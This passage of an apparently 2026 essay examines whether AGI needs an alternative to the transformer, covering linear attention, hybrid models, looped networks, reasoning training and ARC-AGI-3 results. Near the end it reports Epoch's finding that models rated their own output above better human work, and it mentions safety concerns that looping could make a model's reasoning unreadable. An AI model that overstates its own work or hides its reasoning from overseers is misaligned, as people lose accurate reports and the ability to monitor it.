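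The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, but the token limit explains only part of the collapse. At ten tokens a move, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the test allowed. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. Having the model write a program avoids the difficulty because a computer then carries out the moves. That shows what a model can accomplish with tools, but not whether the network can follow a long procedure by itself.

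Two of the Apple results are harder to explain by length. The models wrote less reasoning as they approached the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had room for more. One model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in solvable River Crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, they had learned one puzzle much better than the other and had not learned a general skill that worked for both. This is a failure by ARC Prize's standard of efficient learning, but the experiment tested only transformers, so it cannot show that another architecture would have done better.

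## 2021–2026: networks that compute differently

Researchers have built many networks that change or replace attention but still train in the usual way on large datasets. Most of these designs are meant to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. A smaller group is meant to let a network spend more computation on a problem before it produces any text, which would get around the limit set by a fixed number of layers.

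### What it costs to keep every token

When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in what engineers call the KV cache. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads in each, where every key and every value has 128 entries and each entry occupies 2 bytes. One token then adds:

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 entries × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

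That is about 328 kilobytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. Nvidia's H200, a common chip for running large models, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The cache for a single user's text would fill the memory of more than two of these chips, not counting the model's weights. The chips must also reread the whole cache for every token the model writes.

### A memory of fixed size

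Linear attention replaces the cache with a matrix that never grows. Softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the others, so a transformer has to keep every key until the query arrives. Without softmax, the output is just the sum of each value multiplied by its score, and the network can add up the products of keys and values in advance. It keeps the running total in a matrix S, called the state, and updates it once per token:

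Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value, and kₜvₜᵀ is the grid of numbers from multiplying each entry of the key by each entry of the value. The network looks something up by multiplying the state by the query. With keys and values of 128 entries, the state has 16,384 numbers, as many as the cache needs for 64 tokens. If the model above used such a state in every head, its memory would take up 21 megabytes for text of any length.

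The price is exact recall. Suppose that each key has two entries and each value is a single number. A text gives A as 5 and B as 3, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The state is then 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (5, 3), and either key retrieves the right number. Now the text gives C as 10. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular keys, so C's key has to overlap with the others. If it is (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (11, 11), and all three answers are wrong:

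| Item | Correct value | Linear attention | Linear attention with the delta rule | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| C | 10 | 15.4 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Ordinary attention does well because it stores the three items separately and softmax exaggerates the differences between their scores. The last column assumes that training has made the queries 20 times longer. A real state has 128 dimensions instead of two, but a long document may contain thousands of facts. No update rule can fully solve this, because a fixed set of numbers can hold only a fixed amount of information.

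The delta rule, which gives the DeltaNet design its name, can waste less of the space than plain addition. It first looks up the new key in the state, then stores only the difference between the result and the new value. The state (5, 3) already returns 5.4 for C, so the network adds only the missing 4.6. The rule helps most when a fact changes. If the text had instead changed A to 7, plain addition would have returned 12 for A, and the delta rule 7.

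DeltaNet still keeps outdated facts until something overwrites them. Gated DeltaNet therefore also multiplies the state at each token by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from that token. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate number for each dimension of the key. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, it can then preserve some dimensions while it quickly clears others, and it becomes Gated DeltaNet again if all the numbers are equal. The full rule is:

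Sₜ = S̃ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − S̃ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

S̃ is the old state after forgetting, S̃ᵀkₜ is what it returns for the new key, and βₜ sets the strength of the correction.

State-space models use similar rules, derived from the equations engineers use to describe systems that change over time. S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, updated its state by the same rule at every token, so it could not keep a name while dropping a filler word. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, made the rule depend on the token. Its successor, Mamba-2, is essentially linear attention with a gate but without the delta rule.

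All these networks carry a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does, but they train much faster. Their update rules are linear in the state, unlike an LSTM's, so a chip can combine the updates for a whole block of tokens instead of applying them one at a time.

The delta rule could also let a single layer follow the balls and boxes through any number of swaps, which attention cannot do in a single pass. If βₜ is 2, the key is (1, 0, −1)/√2 and the value is zero, one update exchanges the first and third rows of the state and leaves the second unchanged. Designers usually keep βₜ between 0 and 1, which rules out such exchanges. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that common state-space models share the transformer's limit.

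### Matched comparisons

The most informative comparison is in Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which first tested small two-layer networks on three artificial tasks: reversing a string of random tokens, looking up the values of several keys, and tracking 64 separate stacks as items were added and removed. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate of the linear designs as the texts grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks in this setup, so the update rule matters a great deal.

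Even so, Moonshot did not trust a fixed-size state with long documents. It built a hybrid, whose layers of full attention can retrieve exact details. *Kimi Linear* compares several mixtures trained with the same amount of compute. The scores are perplexities, which are e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| Linear layers for each attention layer | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|
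| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The best and worst mixtures differ in loss by only about 0.03, and the difference between one and three linear layers could easily be chance. Three was the better choice mainly because it made the model more efficient to run.

Zhang and colleagues then trained three larger models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion were active for any one token. The baseline used a form of full attention that already compresses its cache.

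| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The results do not support the abstract's claim of a sizeable lead on every task. Full attention did better on three of the eight long-text tests and equally well in mathematics. But a hybrid that only matches full attention is still a success if it takes less memory or computation to run, and this one needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The cache is smaller because only one layer in four keeps a cache that grows with the text. In the 80-layer example, a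 75% cut would reduce the cache from 328 gigabytes to 82.

Moonshot was testing its own invention, so a rival's replication would be stronger evidence. But the comparison may also have been biased towards full attention, the established design, as such comparisons usually are. In a separate series of smaller models, Moonshot tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them unchanged for Kimi Linear. The other hybrid beat full attention on most short tests but fell behind on long ones, so a hybrid's short-test results may not predict how it handles long inputs.

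### Hybrids in large models

Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2024, was an early large hybrid, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 combine attention with Gated DeltaNet. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several other arrangements, including Zamba, which reuses a single attention module at different depths, and Hymba, which runs attention heads and state-space heads side by side within a layer.

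In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that it keeps full attention in every fourth layer up to the 92nd, and in the 93rd. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Kimi, 2026).

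K3 is good evidence that a model can come close to the frontier with full attention in only about a quarter of its layers. But K3 still uses attention, and no model without any attention appears to have come as close. It is also unclear how much K3's new layers contributed. Moonshot reported that K3 turned compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but this figure also includes gains from better data, a new way for layers to draw on earlier layers, and a sparser mixture of experts.

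MiniMax, another Chinese company, had tried a hybrid and returned to full attention. Its earlier models mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a linear design without the delta rule. Its M2 model of October 2025 used full attention in all 62 layers, as Raschka describes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Haohai Sun, who led M2's initial training, explained the decision on 30 October, the day Kimi Linear appeared.

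Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that MiniMax's hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it had clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team designed a test for this and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the team did not know whether the test would still predict performance in bigger models, or what other weaknesses they had missed.

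Sun's other reasons concerned engineering. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but it is more sensitive to rounding errors, and existing software uses the chips less efficiently when running it. It also complicates prefix caching, in which a company saves the work done on the start of a conversation to reuse later. The company can cut off an ordinary cache at any token, but it can return a fixed-size state to an earlier point only if it saved a copy there.

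Sun thought these engineering problems looked solvable, and Moonshot has since written caching software for K3. The reasoning problem is more serious because ordinary tests did not detect the loss of ability. K3's performance suggests that the loss came from MiniMax's design and not from hybrids in general, although the companies have not run the same tests on their models.

MiniMax also tried to convert a partly trained transformer into a different hybrid, in which some layers could attend only to nearby tokens. Its performance dropped noticeably as texts grew longer. The attention heads used for retrieval had formed early in training, and later training could hardly change them. A company that wants a good hybrid may therefore have to train one from the start, which would cost much more.

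By May 2026 MiniMax was preparing to change course again, this time to sparse attention. A sparse model still keeps a record of earlier tokens, but each new token draws on only some of them. According to company figures in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), reading was 9.7 times as fast and writing 15.6 times as fast for a text of a million tokens. Sparse attention avoids the main weakness of a fixed-size state, because the model can still look up an exact earlier token if it selects the right one. It also departs less from the transformer.

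### Filling in text out of order

Text diffusion models, which start from blanks or random tokens and fill in many at once, can be faster than ordinary language models. They also suit problems whose parts constrain one another, such as a crossword. A team called the ARChitects took second place in the 2025 ARC Prize contest with a diffusion model that could refine its own answers. The model scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize (2025) described it as a substantial improvement on the ordinary language model the team had used the year before.

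Most text diffusion models are transformers in which attention can use both earlier and later tokens. They change the training objective and how the model produces text, so even a great success for diffusion would be little evidence about whether AGI needs a replacement for attention.

### Networks that repeat their layers

A looped network that repeats four layers 32 times performs 128 steps in sequence with the weights of only four layers. This lets it do several steps of work before it outputs a token.

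Reasoning in vectors could be more efficient than writing the steps down, but nobody can read the steps. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector with 4,096 entries of 2 bytes each has room for 65,536. In principle, the vector could hold several possible solutions at once, while a written sentence usually gives one.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for such designs. Language models with recurrent depth, the simplest kind of looped network, do better on some reasoning tests when they run more loops. Theorists have shown that looped transformers can imitate limited amounts of written reasoning. Written reasoning still has advantages for some tasks, such as approximate counting, where sampling many possible answers helps.

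Looping gets around the limit on depth only if the number of loops can grow with the problem. A network that always stops after 16 loops is deeper, but its depth is still fixed.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that Llion Jones co-founded after leaving Google, took the idea further from the transformer. In its 2025 Continuous Thought Machine, each artificial neuron has its own small network that processes the recent history of its inputs. The machine runs through a series of internal steps and bases its answer on which neurons' activity rises and falls together. Sakana demonstrated it on tasks such as mazes and image recognition, which are too different from a language model's work to show whether it could compete with one.

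### Crediting the wrong part

In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published a looped network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had only 27 million weights and two connected modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient modelled this arrangement on the brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reported nearly perfect results on difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes. HRM also scored 41% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC tests, which was higher than some much larger models scored.

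In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize first checked HRM's reported score. HRM solved 32% of hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 result was a larger drop from the reported score than usual, but still impressive for the model's size. ARC Prize then ran an ablation, removing or changing one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributed.

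| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Run the outer loop 8 times instead of once | Score doubles |
| Train only on the tasks in the test set, not on other tasks as well | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The two-module design, which had attracted most of the attention, contributed little. Even the 5 points may overstate its value, because HRM used more compute than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for the model to improve. This loop also works with an ordinary transformer, and Sapient had written much less about it than about the two modules.

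Much of the gain from looping came from training, not just from longer computation at test time. A model trained with up to 16 loops scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single loop, even when both answered in a single pass.

Each ARC task includes a few worked examples. HRM's training data mattered because it included these examples from the tasks later used to test it, though not the test answers. HRM also received an identification number for each task. During testing, its only inputs were the new grid and this number. It therefore relied on what were in effect separate small programs for each puzzle, stored in its weights, and could not attempt a puzzle whose number was absent from its training data.

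Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million weights. It starts with a guess and a set of internal notes. In each round, it updates the notes several times, using the question and the current guess, and then uses the notes to improve the guess. Using up to 16 rounds, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified when it announced its 2025 contest results, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

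The smaller model's success confirmed that the hierarchy was unnecessary, but the loop again explains only part of the performance. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among the answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised the accuracy of the model's first answer by 10.75 points. When the same study replaced a puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), additions that did not rely on the hierarchy raised HRM's score on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

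The same mistake is easy to make with any new architecture. A new design often arrives with new data, a new training recipe and more computation at test time, but press releases usually focus on the design. The way to check is to train and test a transformer the same way. ARC Prize did this with a few experiments on a small model, but at K3's size it would be extremely expensive.

### The Dragon Hatchling

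Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, combines a fixed-size state with repeated layers. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of artificial neurons that processes a text and strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. In the version that runs on ordinary chips, this amounts to linear attention with very long keys. A model with 25 million weights has 32,768 neurons and a state of 8.4 million numbers in each layer, about a third of the number of weights. Only a few neurons are active at once, which should reduce interference between stored facts.

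Kosowski and colleagues found that the Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as transformers of GPT-2's design on language and translation, at sizes from 10 million to a billion weights. This is respectable for such a different network, but GPT-2 dates from 2019. The comparison also matched the models by number of weights. The Dragon Hatchling uses the same weights in every layer, so it may do several times as much computation per weight as an ordinary transformer, and a comparison at equal compute would be fairer.

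Engdahl and colleagues, who also work mainly at Pathway, built a version called BDH-CQ for ARC puzzles in August 2026. It reads a test puzzle's worked examples into its state when it is given the puzzle, whereas HRM trains on those examples beforehand. It then loops over the problem and produces an answer without writing any steps. With 150 million weights, it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at $0.0007 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, had solved 34.2% at its low setting, at 57 times the cost per task, or about 11 times after OpenAI cut its prices.

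Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* put the elevenfold saving in its headline. But BDH-CQ should be cheaper than Luna, because it trained only on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna can also write code and discuss history. The two costs may also not be comparable, since Pathway's is an estimate of chip time and Luna's may be based on the price OpenAI charges. Outside auditors reproduced the score, but they are co-authors of the paper and did not see the weights. Pathway also keeps the details of the architecture secret.

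In one test of how far it could extend a rule, BDH-CQ had to sort coloured bars by length after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with up to five bars, but solved only 8 of 24 problems with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding an example with eight bars helped, but it still solved only 13 of 24 in a follow-up test. BDH-CQ also solved every puzzle that required moving and rotating a pattern, but none that required moving a pattern and swapping two of its colours.

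This resembles the failure that Dziri and colleagues found in transformers, which multiplied numbers well at the sizes they were trained on but badly at larger ones. A network that can loop can repeat a step as often as a problem requires, but training does not necessarily teach it to. Engdahl and colleagues did find that more internal computation raised overall accuracy, from 21% at the lowest setting to 29.5% at the highest. They also report that early training runs with up to 600 billion weights follow scaling laws like a transformer's, but they give no test results for those models.

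### Lower costs and new abilities

So far, the benefit of linear attention, hybrids and sparse attention is almost entirely that they use less compute. Sun asks whether anyone would bother with them if compute were unlimited, and calls the search for efficient attention "a race to save compute". That seems right, because full attention can do whatever these designs do with a long text, given enough compute, and Kimi Linear's higher scores are a modest gain that a little more training could also bring.

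Greater efficiency can still extend what a model does in practice. If a million tokens hold about two weeks of a person's working conversation, a model that needs a quarter of the cache per token could hold about eight weeks in the same memory. Efficiency on long texts also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model may write many long attempts at each problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same mathematics problems, the hybrid improved faster. A forecaster should treat gains like these as additional compute, which speeds up progress without removing a limit on what models can do.

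Looped networks, and delta rules that can perform swaps, are more likely to offer a new ability, because they can do computations in one pass that a transformer of fixed depth cannot. But a transformer can usually do the same computations by writing out its steps. To support the claim that AGI needs a new architecture, a looped network would have to solve problems that a transformer with the same data and training compute could not solve, however many steps it wrote out. A fair test would include problems much longer than any in training, since a network that had learned a general procedure should still be able to solve them.

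None of the looped networks described here has passed such a test. HRM came closest to a direct comparison, and a plain transformer nearly matched it. These experiments used small networks and narrow puzzles, so they are weak evidence that looping would fail at a larger scale. For now, the strongest case for looped networks is that they might reason with much less computation, and even that still needs to be tested against plain networks trained for the same job.

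## 2024–2026: reasoning models and the tests they were expected to fail

While researchers tried looped networks on small puzzles, the frontier labs made their models much better at reasoning by training them differently. The new models passed tests that earlier language models had failed so badly that many people blamed the architecture.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In 2022 researchers found that language models answered hard questions better when prompted to write out their steps. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train models to do this unprompted, and announced the first, o1 and o3, in 2024.

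In a simple version of this training, the model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer and makes, say, eight attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage, A, is its score minus this average, so A is 0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower this quantity for every token in every attempt:

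−A × log p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote. Ordinary training on text lowers −log p, which is the same formula with A always equal to 1. The differences are that the model now writes its own training text, and that a negative A makes the tokens of a failed attempt less likely.

The model can learn to reason without anyone showing it how. If attempts in which it checks its work succeed more often, training makes checking more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. LeCun's argument left out this practice in error correction.

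In this example, the model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, because every score then equals the average and every advantage is 0. Developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they also need a reliable way to check the answers. Mathematics and programming offer plenty of both, but no program can reliably grade a business plan.

This training does not change the design of the attention mechanism or the layers. It works partly because a transformer that writes out its steps can do computations it cannot do in a single pass. As far as is publicly known, the first reasoning models kept their predecessors' architecture, so the predecessors had lacked the new abilities because of how developers trained and used them.

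### Puzzles that resisted scaling

The ARC-AGI tests became the best-known check on whether a model can handle something new. The first version, from 2019, uses coloured-grid puzzles that each have their own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

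Language models grew enormously over the next four years but still did badly on the 2019 puzzles. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes this to their reliance on patterns from their training data, and reports that even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on the puzzles without reasoning. The breakthrough came in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, but a few weeks later ARC Prize (2025) summed up the position as "New ideas still needed."

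ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, but newer models soon beat that, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, less than a year and a half after the test's release.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of these scores. A lab can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's number codes for the colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though we can't tell from this how much that raised its score. Practice matters a great deal under ARC Prize's definition of intelligence,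 because a person can solve these puzzles without any.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that in harder levels. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private, and made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

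The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

Level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. The score is capped slightly above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first and then gets stuck scores one fifteenth, or 6.7%. A score of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 7.8% of the games.

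ARC Prize (2026) announced that "Humans score 100%", but this means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game completed it. The baseline for each level is the median among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the way ARC Prize set the baseline would put the average tester below 100% anyway. An average person would probably score even lower on the private games, which are harder.

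### From under 1% to 62.7%

At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. These are the main results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, all in its standard harness:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

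The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 looked fundamental. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed within six moves that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the bucket before dipping it. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout. Opus also won the first level of a game with a false theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and failed. A critic could reasonably have concluded that these models could see what happened in a game but not build a working model of it.

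Within months, newer models could do this. ARC Prize found that Sol nearly always worked out a game's basic mechanics but lost later, when it had to combine them into a long plan, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording object positions, the game's rules and the exact order of its next moves.

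A different kind of network had done better in a preview contest in summer 2025. The winning entry used a small convolutional network, trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. This is weak evidence for other architectures, because the program won by trying as many promising actions as it could, which ARC-AGI-3 later penalised. The games were also different, so the score is not comparable with those in the table.

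Labs may have trained their newer models on invented games with hidden rules, as ARC Prize suspects they did with puzzles. Making the private games unlike the public ones reduces the benefit of such training but can't remove it. Some evidence suggests that Astra's improvement was narrow. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the firm Artificial Analysis's broad index of tests, even though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's. The index may not measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, but a large general gain in intelligence should have shown up on other tests too.

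### What the model could remember

OpenAI blamed part of Sol's low score on the standard harness. After each action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning but kept its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 pictures at one character per cell. One level of a public game takes a person about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of the level before a model reached the end.

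OpenAI reran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

When Astra arrived, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the cost of each run:

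| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned, as long as its memory was preserved. With preserved memory and no reasoning, it did better than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. There should be little private thinking to preserve when reasoning is off, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from better handling of the game's history.

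The network evidently could learn nearly every game, but in the standard harness it lost some of what it had learned. This weakens the argument that frozen weights prevent a model from acquiring a new skill, at least when the skill takes a few hundred actions to learn and the record of those actions, or a good summary, stays available to the model. It is much weaker evidence about a job that lasts for months and would fill the context many times. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra* that repeated summaries can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. Its coding product now lets Astra keep notes and search its old contexts, which extends the model's memory through software without changing the network.

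ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to manage with notes it chooses to keep. That is a fair thing to test, but the human players kept their memories between moves, and would presumably have played badly if they had forgotten their reasoning after each one. The 99.9% is therefore the better figure for comparing Astra with people, and the 62.7% for comparing it with other models. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses, as TNW admitted of its own coverage.

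Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the harness, but it gives the GPT-6 family's score as 99.95%, so the top scores presumably come from runs with preserved memory.

Good harnesses had already helped much weaker models. In May, two outside teams reported 38.1% and 63.1% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. But a harness made for some games could be useless in others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

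### Fewer moves, more money

With its memory preserved and reasoning at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI, thinking that even a model that eventually solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now thinks frontier models follow a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood the mechanics plays about as efficiently as a person.

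This result is serious evidence against the view that transformers learn too slowly, because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the player needed. But that number doesn't include the experience a model had before the game began, or the thinking it does during the game. A model can consider millions of possibilities between moves without lowering its score.

Astra's 99.9% run, however, cost about 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human testers, excluding bonuses. The run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Testers received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize also put the cost of the electricity a human brain would use at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human can" therefore depends on which resource the definition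 counts. Prices also fall quickly, so the cost is a poor basis for claiming a permanent ceiling.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

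The series is a useful record of how claims about a ceiling have fared. Each version identified a real weakness, and each time new models overcame most of it, most recently in little more than five months. A sceptic can always say that the next test will expose the true limit, but that is a testable prediction only if the sceptic names an ability and says how long transformers will go without it.

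### Proofs and ordinary work

Originality is one such ability, and the mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that models have at least some of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. In October, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous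 problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so he shares the credit for that idea. People also posed all four problems, and Hassabis's standard for AGI includes thinking of the conjecture, but it is no longer plausible that these models can only rearrange proofs they have seen.

Ordinary work has proved harder in some ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also rated their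 own output above better work by people. In one partial success, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the contrast with mathematics fits the way labs train reasoning models. A program can check whether a proof is right. Deciding whether a report has found the most important point takes judgement, and a model that prefers its own work to better work would be a bad judge to use in training. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts this pattern, arguing that today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and gets exact feedback on whether its answers are right.

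*ARC-AGI-3* contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound by knowledge of a field. That seems too strong, since a good chess player or lawyer often reasons badly about medicine. In any case, the lack of a reliable way to mark answers is a problem with the training method. A network without attention would have the same problem if developers trained it the same way, so Epoch's results are evidence that something is missing but give little reason to think it is a new architecture.

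### What the labs disclose

All this evidence bears on transformers only if the models are transformers, and the companies reveal little about their models' architectures. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes its data and reinforcement learning in general terms, and its account of training doesn't mention the architecture. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a leak. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes a report by The Information that part of Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's researchers responded that they had limited the looping to keep the model's written reasoning readable.

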